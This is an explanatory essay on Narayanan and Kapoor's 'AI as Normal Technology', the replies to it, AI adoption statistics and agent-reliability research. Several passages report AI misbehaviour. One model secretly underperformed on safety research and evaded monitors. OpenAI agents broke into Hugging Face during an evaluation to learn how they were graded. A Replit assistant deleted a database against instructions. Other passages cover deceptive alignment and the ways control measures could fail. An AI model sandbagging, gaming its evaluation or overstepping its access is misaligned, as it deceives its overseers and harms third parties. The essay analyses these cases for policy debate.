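# Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology": slow diffusion, human control and the replies

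## What Narayanan and Kapoor argue about technology, power and control

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in April 2025. The essay argues that artificial intelligence will change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, and that people and organisations can stay in control of it without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to the digital-rights group EFF. He and Kapoor also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book on what AI can and cannot do. Readers often contrast the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month in which AI takes over AI research and soon reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans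 at nearly all cognitive tasks.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool today, predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and argue that society should treat it as one. A reader can accept some of these claims without the others. *AI 2027*, for example, largely accepts the description of current systems but rejects the prediction.

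The word "normal" has misled people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that they never meant that AI is mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". Powerful technologies have social effects that nobody can predict from their design. They point out that AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected did not happen.

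### From invention to diffusion

The argument about speed depends on four terms. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means building products and applications from those methods. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, often through changes to firms, laws and habits. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law: the next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

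Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI take time to reach practical use. They compare AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human within hours, with self-driving cars. Both improved through the same kind of loop, in which a better system gathers better data and the data improve the system. For cars the loop took more than two decades, because a mistake can kill someone and developers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. They call the underlying difficulty the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. Other delays have nothing to do with safety. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, so developers may have to repeat the learning loop sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. New knowledge about medicines or economic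 policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone scale up at will.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the driving example. It argues that a teenager can learn to drive within months of occasional lessons, and that the quickest drive tolerably after less than a day's total time at the wheel. The group attributes the two decades in the example to how much data current AI needs per lesson learned, which can shrink. This is a fair objection to the length of the loop, but it mostly leaves the points about tacit knowledge and the social cost of experiments unanswered. The reply does suggest that a sufficiently efficient learner could learn a good deal about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations ChatGPT has each day.

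Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the separation of stages that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. They argue that the speed of progress in the laboratory therefore matters less than it seems to, and that individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that this would remain true even if AI began to improve its own methods.

### Capability, power and loss of control

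In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of runaway AI into two steps. First, rising capability may give AI systems more and more power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. Second, great power may lead to a loss of human control. They expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, so any objection has to be to one or both of these steps.

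People who worry about superintelligence tend to expect that a capable enough system will gain power whatever its operators permit. They therefore try to prevent a powerful system from doing harm through alignment, the effort to make an AI system itself act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit what a system may access, spend, change or decide. They have little confidence in any plan that lets an AI become powerful and then relies on its good behaviour.

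Narayanan and Kapoor support the first link by arguing that comparisons of intelligence between species have no clear definition and no single scale. Modern humans differ little in body and brain from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they argue that an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

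The AI Futures Project answers the point about definitions with a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. A snake can be longer than a person but narrower, and a person standing on a train is in some sense bigger than the train, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. The group thinks intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would make bad predictions about both Mozart and the shrew.

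The parody is effective against the complaint that intelligence has no clear measure, but less so against the comparison with AI-assisted people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If most important work were like chess, the assisted human would add nothing and the comparison would fail. They reply that chess rewards speed, which few real tasks do. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep control of the whole system.

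Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many fields chance makes some error unavoidable, and that skilled humans are already close to the minimum. They make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events, and that it will not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say existing studies don't settle the second prediction because the subjects had so little to lose. In one study, the cost was a £20 bonus that went to charity.

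The AI Futures Project accepts that such a floor exists but sees no reason why it should lie at the human level. There is also no single human level. Larger populations produce more extreme talents, and better methods then outperform them. Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who outdid earlier experts, and the forecasting site Metaculus later combined forecasts in ways that beat individuals. Someone writing in 1980 might have taken professional pundits to be the limit. The group grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since there may be little room to improve on the best humans. But a limit in forecasting is little evidence of one in fields with more room for improvement. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since conceded that they underplayed how unevenly AI abilities develop and so underestimated how fast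 AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

### Kinds of control, and the work they leave to people

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the debate about controlling AI keeps returning to two extremes. One is to align the model and let it make the safety decisions. The other is a strict version of "human in the loop", in which a person approves every AI decision. They argue that this person soon starts approving decisions without really checking them, or else a less careful rival works faster and wins.

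Between the extremes lies a large stock of ordinary engineering practice:

- Auditors assess a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software watches it in operation and calls in a person when its behaviour departs from what its operators expect.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a set threshold.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", which comes from cybersecurity, a system gets access only to what its task requires.
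- Designers can make consequential actions reversible, so that a person who notices a mistake late can still undo it.

AI safety research has added further methods, such as having a simpler, more dependable model oversee a more capable one, or having a system learn when to pass a decision to a human.

Controlling AI takes labour, so Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it. They compare this to factories, where machines took over most of the manual effort and people now program robots, manage quality checks and respond to breakdowns. Specification is harder than it sounds, as firms that outsource software find. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be constantly tempted to remove these human checkpoints and let AI run large tasks from end to end. They also expect the resulting errors to discourage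 this, because poorly controlled AI will fail too often to make business sense. Their forecast about jobs depends on whether competition favours firms that keep human control.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with making chatbots less offensive and easier to sell, and with hindering casual wrongdoers, but they deny that it can be the main defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from phishing, because the harm depends on how an attacker combines the email with stolen data and other steps. The defences that work against phishing are downstream of the model: spam filters, browser warnings, operating-system security and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI too.

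They are also sceptical that a misaligned system would get far. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that such a system would have to perform well on smaller jobs long before any firm gave it real authority. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly robbed a shop, for example, the firm would not use it again.

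This works well against a machine that takes instructions too literally, but much less well against one that behaves during tests and misbehaves later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem to work on during development and throughout use, and they argue that defenders have several advantages. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use AI to detect deception, and add several independent safeguards in case detection fails.

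The AI Futures Project thinks that controls of this sort suit an early stage, while AI is near human level. At that stage control gives people more time, and in the *AI 2027* scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The group expects control to fail against a far more capable adversary, and illustrates this with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which your enemy is either the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, or somebody else. A good password will probably stop somebody else, but nothing you can do with passwords will stop the Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that you can tell your friends from your enemies, that your enemies won't use a state's resources against you, and that they can't overturn the law that protects you. Intelligence agencies can't assume any of this, so they put great effort into ensuring that their own agents are loyal,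 which is the counterpart of alignment.

The Mossad analogy assumes part of what is in dispute. The Mossad is dangerous because it already has money, staff, drones and the backing of a state. In the terms of the two-link chain, it has power, and the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are meant to keep an AI system from acquiring any. The analogy holds only if capability alone is enough for a system to get past those controls and acquire such resources. The AI Futures Project believes it will be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the 2025 guide that much of what limits an AI's power lies outside the AI, where they think it belongs, and that an AI therefore can't remove those limits by redesigning itself.

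Events in 2026 tested the position with less capable AI. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Earlier in the year, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input) reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Many AI safety researchers treated that incident as a crisis for alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed missing precautions.

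Kapoor and Narayanan side more with the practitioners. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that additional investment will do more good in control than in alignment. They add that controlling AI agents remains an unsolved problem and that work on it will fall behind without funding. They take some comfort that the trouble surfaced early, when rogue agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

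Narayanan and Kapoor now concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The second concession bears on the premise that risk arises at deployment, because these agents were still being tested and slow diffusion did not protect Hugging Face.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

The preference for downstream defences also shapes Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice. They favour resilience (preparing society to limit and absorb harm) over nonproliferation (restricting who may have powerful AI). Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the know-how has already spread widely and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher.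 They also think nonproliferation would leave society brittle. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would appeal both to people who see AI as normal technology and to people who worry about superintelligence. These include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. The exceptions are open model releases and wide access for defenders, which help if AI is normal technology but, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, could make a superintelligence harder to contain. The two recommend going ahead with these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

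In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow effects on jobs but rejected their calm about risk. Replying in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they conceded that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They present this as a clarification, and the original essay did treat misuse separately, but it removes a reassurance that many readers had drawn from the diffusion argument. Protection from misuse then depends on the balance between attack and defence in each field and on society's willingness to prepare. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had judged that automated discovery of software flaws tends to favour defenders. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset that balance, and they called for urgent action. They also blame "sclerosis"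 in the US federal government for the lack of investment so far, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on acting before the harm occurs.

One critic reaches a similar policy from the opposite premise. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls it deeply wrong to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, and concludes that nobody should therefore slow down work on defence.

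### What the thesis leaves out, and what both camps affirm

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. AI in that world is already far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they decline to guess what comes next. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and distinct dynamics. This is a large gap in a thesis about power, and *AI 2027* counts the military among the three adopters that matter most, along with governments and AI companies.

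Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no probability for AI catastrophe, arguing that such estimates have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model behind them. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because its true probability might be zero and further research could clarify it. The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It adds that many people dismissed the coronavirus on similar grounds in early 2020. The objection is a strong one against anyone who treats "speculative" as a reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for preparation, mostly of kinds that would be worth having anyway.

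In November 2025 the two sides set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after a July workshop where participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do faster and more cheaply. All of them say AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, although the *AI 2027* side adds in a footnote that it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. If strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, things would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or lost its use. They don't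 expect this, because they think strong AGI would require a long feedback loop with the real world and could not be developed entirely in a laboratory.

They agreed that AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. All thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035.

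They jointly support outside audits, disclosure by AI developers, and governments with the expertise to follow the industry. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself rapidly and in secret inside a company, whether or not this led to superintelligence. They say current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. *AI 2027* leaves open the possibility of later handing important decisions to systems that have been rigorously shown to be safe.

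The statement comes closest to the original disagreement when it discusses alignment. Both camps say alignment is unsolved, want more research on it, and advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it the power it would need to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can follow that advice indefinitely, with alignment as a useful supplement. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment itself extremely important for strong AGI.

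## How fast AI is spreading: history and adoption data

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy rests first on history. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on Paul A. David's account of how factories adopted electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This was partly due to inertia, but factory owners also found that electric power did little for efficiency until they redesigned the whole factory layout around the production line. Firms also needed new ways of organising work, which they could find only by experiment, and workers with more autonomy, which required different hiring and training.

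David's account of the dynamo shows that a technology can work well and be widely available for a generation without raising output much, but it gives no way to calculate how long the delay will be for AI. Computers seem to have followed a similar path. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and decentralised decisions. This second case makes the mechanism more believable, but AI differs from both technologies in ways that could shorten the delay. People can use chatbots on devices they already own, and AI could help firms redesign their work, which a dynamo could not do.

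### Old statistics and a failed hospital tool

Many organisations still use very old methods where mistakes have serious consequences. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 applications used to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or what will happen to them. Examples include predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the applications use simple statistical models, chiefly regression, with a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex machine-learning methods are rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no applications that used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because developers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave in every setting.

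Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the variables it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. That variable is a very good predictor in old patient records, which include both the prescription and the diagnosis. But in practice the tool has to warn doctors before they start treatment, when there is no prescription to use. The validation had therefore partly measured the tool's ability to identify cases that doctors were already treating.

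The episode is good evidence that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. It is weaker evidence that caution slows adoption, since hospitals were using the tool when it failed.

### Many users, few hours

Anyone can try a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy it, so Narayanan and Kapoor use survey data for this kind of AI. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. They found that 39% of adults used generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video. The essay rounds this to 40%. Among workers, 28% used it for their jobs and 11% did so daily. Based on how often and how intensively people said they used it, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI was assisting between 0.5% and 3.5% of all US work hours.

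To convert hours into productivity, Bick and colleagues assumed that AI raises a worker's hourly output on an assisted task by 25%, the median result of five randomised studies. (At that rate, the same work takes 20% less time.) Multiplying the low and high estimates of the share of work hours assisted by AI, 0.5% and 3.5%, by 0.25 gives 0.125% and 0.875%, so at 2024 levels of use the gain in labour productivity would have been under 1%. They warned that this estimate holds only if results from small studies carry over to the whole economy.

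Bick, Blandin and Deming have since repeated the survey every quarter and revised their 2024 figures upwards. They also ask people who used generative AI at work in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. They publish this measure as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That series, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* supply the revised and spring figures in the table. The newest figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

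| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | August 2024, first published | 2024, revised | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 39% | 45% | 62% | 61% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 28% | 33% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Work hours it assists | 0.5–3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours it saves | not asked | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The revised figures show that the essay's range for work hours was too low even for its own date. Its method, applied to August 2026, gives a productivity gain of about 1.3%. Workers' own estimates are higher. They report saving 2.1% of work hours while using AI for 5.3%, which implies that an hour with AI replaces about 1.4 hours without it. They may be overestimating the savings. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*, report that measured gains lag behind perceived ones.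 But the time-savings question also measures the heaviest users' savings poorly, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week. Even so, a saving of about 2% nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared is some of the best evidence for slow diffusion.

The fall in work use between spring and August 2026 is harder to interpret. The time-savings series also dipped in the summer of 2025 and then recovered, so a single quarter's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

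One poll is much harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Narayanan and Kapoor have always said to track intensity of use rather than the number of users, and this measure of intensity more than doubled in five months. Much of the increase may have happened outside work, since the share of work hours spent using AI did not rise over roughly the same period.

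Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI was spreading faster than the personal computer had. The 2024 survey found that 39.5% of adults used generative AI after two years, against 20% for the PC after three. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a PC cost far more than a chatbot and that the comparison ignored hours of use. Price matters less at work, where the employer usually buys the computer, and the 2024 survey found similar adoption rates there. But the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* finds generative AI ahead at work too. Harvard University now estimates that it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took, though this doesn't answer the objection about hours of use.

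### Do the boldest users set the pace?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most conservative adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

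The group also argues that chatbots spread differently from tools like Epic's. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital's medical director has to attend long meetings, pay a company millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the software and send doctors for training. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco area, does this regularly, as do a growing number of his colleagues. Chatbots are general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, that people can fit them into their work with almost no preparation, often against company policy. On this view, the list of 50 predictive applications is outdated because it reflects the 2010s, when courts and hospitals had no use for other AI.

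As evidence, the group cites one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It doesn't say how often people used the tools, so these figures show wide use but not heavy use. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 US workers, reported by KSL, nearly half used AI at least a few times a year and about a quarter used it a few times a week, but only 12% used it daily. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair for some decisions, but an estimate of national productivity has to include how long people use AI.

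The claim that people bypass their institutions has better support. In early 2024 a Census Bureau survey found that only 5.4% of firms used AI, far below the share of workers who said they did. Bick and colleagues concluded that people were using it in firms that had not officially adopted it. Some of this gap came from the survey's narrow wording. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and it then broadened the question to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A large gap remained after the change. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that at the end of 2025 about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work.

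Yet one result in the 2024 survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Some 27% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI, and 83% of those workers used it, compared with 7% of workers who reported no encouragement. About four in five users therefore had an employer who encouraged it. The correlation does not prove that encouragement causes use, because enthusiastic staff may also persuade their managers. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most users take up AI without their employer's knowledge.

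In the St. Louis Fed study, the same three economists and Tyler Schumacher conclude that AI adoption is widespread but shallow. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 about which of their tasks AI regularly helps them complete. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who do them.

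It also finds caution where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it. Researchers often rate jobs by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle help with. Exposure scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 17% do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance, where privacy rules and the harm from errors are major concerns. Use is higher than predicted for legal research. Chatbots have entered law and medicine, as the AI Futures Project says, but less readily for tasks where a mistake or a leak would do the most harm.

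In most occupations, some workers use AI and most do not, even when they do much the same work. Age, education and sex explain little of this difference. Experience explains more, as people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. The diffusion argument predicts this slow learning, but the learning also suggests that people will use AI for more tasks even if the technology doesn't improve.

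### Software, where adoption is furthest along

Programmers adopted AI early, their output is easy to count, and they face little regulation. If AI can transform work within a few years, software is a likely place to see it.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

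Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company didn't meet its target until the tenth month, and the announcement had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept climbing as that developer gained experience. After allowing for company-wide changes in each month, the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, less than the overall doubling. Two other statistical methods gave much smaller gains, one of them indistinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

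The company's experience partly resembles electrification. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12%, a statistically insignificant amount, in older ones, much as electric power did little for a factory with an old layout. (The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.) But the change was faster than electrification, as the company reorganised code review, a central part of its work, in under a year. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to discourage firms from removing human checks, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That crude measure misses outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers consider the company so favourable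 a setting that its gains are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

The number of pull requests can double without the amount of useful software doubling. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examine this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include few people using AI without the researchers' knowledge. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software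 by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With equal weights on both inputs, chosen here for illustration, the standard formula is:

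output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. As the amount of code grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Infinite code with the same human effort would therefore raise output at that stage by only 26%. Other weights would change this ceiling but not remove it. AI can raise the ceiling by taking over the later work as well, and Demirer and colleagues find that agents have begun to do so. Code completion alone raised releases by 10%, a third of the gain from all three kinds of tool together.

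The last bottleneck may be getting people to use new software. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for business customers or for themselves, which is the kind He and colleagues studied.

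The two studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is a gap between what AI produces and what reaches users. They fit less well with a delay of decades, because both gains grew substantially within a few years.

### Jobs and growth

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Thompson judged that the thesis was consistent with much of what had happened so far. US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, although ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. Thompson then asked what would follow if the thesis were wrong and AI began to improve itself. National statistics from 2026 provide little evidence about whether that will happen.

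Those statistics are a weak test of the economic claim too. A saving of about 2% of work hours over nearly four years is roughly half a percent a year, which ordinary swings in growth could easily hide. *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will look normal until it can do nearly everything top humans can, so both sides would have predicted the average growth seen in 2026. In *The AI Moment?*, a speech that February, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco president Daly (2026) still called AI's effect on productivity uncertain.

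National averages can also hide large losses in small occupations. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 end to end, not even a translator's. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that translators and copywriters had already suffered substantial job losses. Both statements can be true, because an employer may need fewer people if they only have to check AI's drafts.

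## What tests show about reliability and automated AI research

Programmers could adopt AI early partly because a colleague can check code before anyone relies on it. An agent that works alone has no such check, and small error rates compound over a long job. Suppose a job has 100 independent steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

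This arithmetic is too pessimistic about an agent that notices its own errors. If the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, and the 37% chance of success rises to 90%. But some mistakes can't be repaired. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The steps also aren't independent, since an agent that misreads a request at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

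Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggest that accumulating errors are only part of the problem. METR rates each task by how long it takes a person, then estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding what to hand over without review. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% length was about 12 hours and the 80% length about 70 minutes. If errors built up at a constant rate, as in the worked example, the 80% length would be much longer, at about a third of the 50% length, or nearly four hours. It seems the model failed at many fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length, while completing some very long ones.

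### Measuring the capability-reliability gap

Narayanan is also an author of the Rabanser paper, which first appeared in February 2026 and later added newer models. Its authors took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. (The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.)

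| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent do the same thing each time? | Five runs of every task, comparing results, actions and costs | Little improvement; smaller models often match or beat larger ones |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy with reworded instructions, faulty tools or new data formats, as a share of normal accuracy | Most models cope well with faults and new formats; rewording still trips many |
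| Predictability: does it know when it will fail? | The agent's own confidence rating after each task, compared with the result | Average confidence is more accurate; on GAIA, models are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety: how bad are its failures? | A language model looks for broken rules and grades the harm | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

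The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a good average. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

One of the consistency measures accounts for some of this in a way that flatters the thesis. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is:

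(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If a better model succeeds in two of the five runs, the score falls to 0.04, although most users would prefer the better model. Progress that turns impossible tasks into occasional successes therefore lowers consistency until the successes become regular. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy because users can learn what not to give an agent that always fails at the same things. But agents may have become more useful even if the score is flat.

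The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that led the field in late 2026. Its most useful point for the diffusion argument is Rabanser and colleagues' observation that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. That would explain why coding assistants, whose users can catch their mistakes, spread widely while they were still unreliable, and why customer-service agents are harder to sell.

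### Benchmarks and real work

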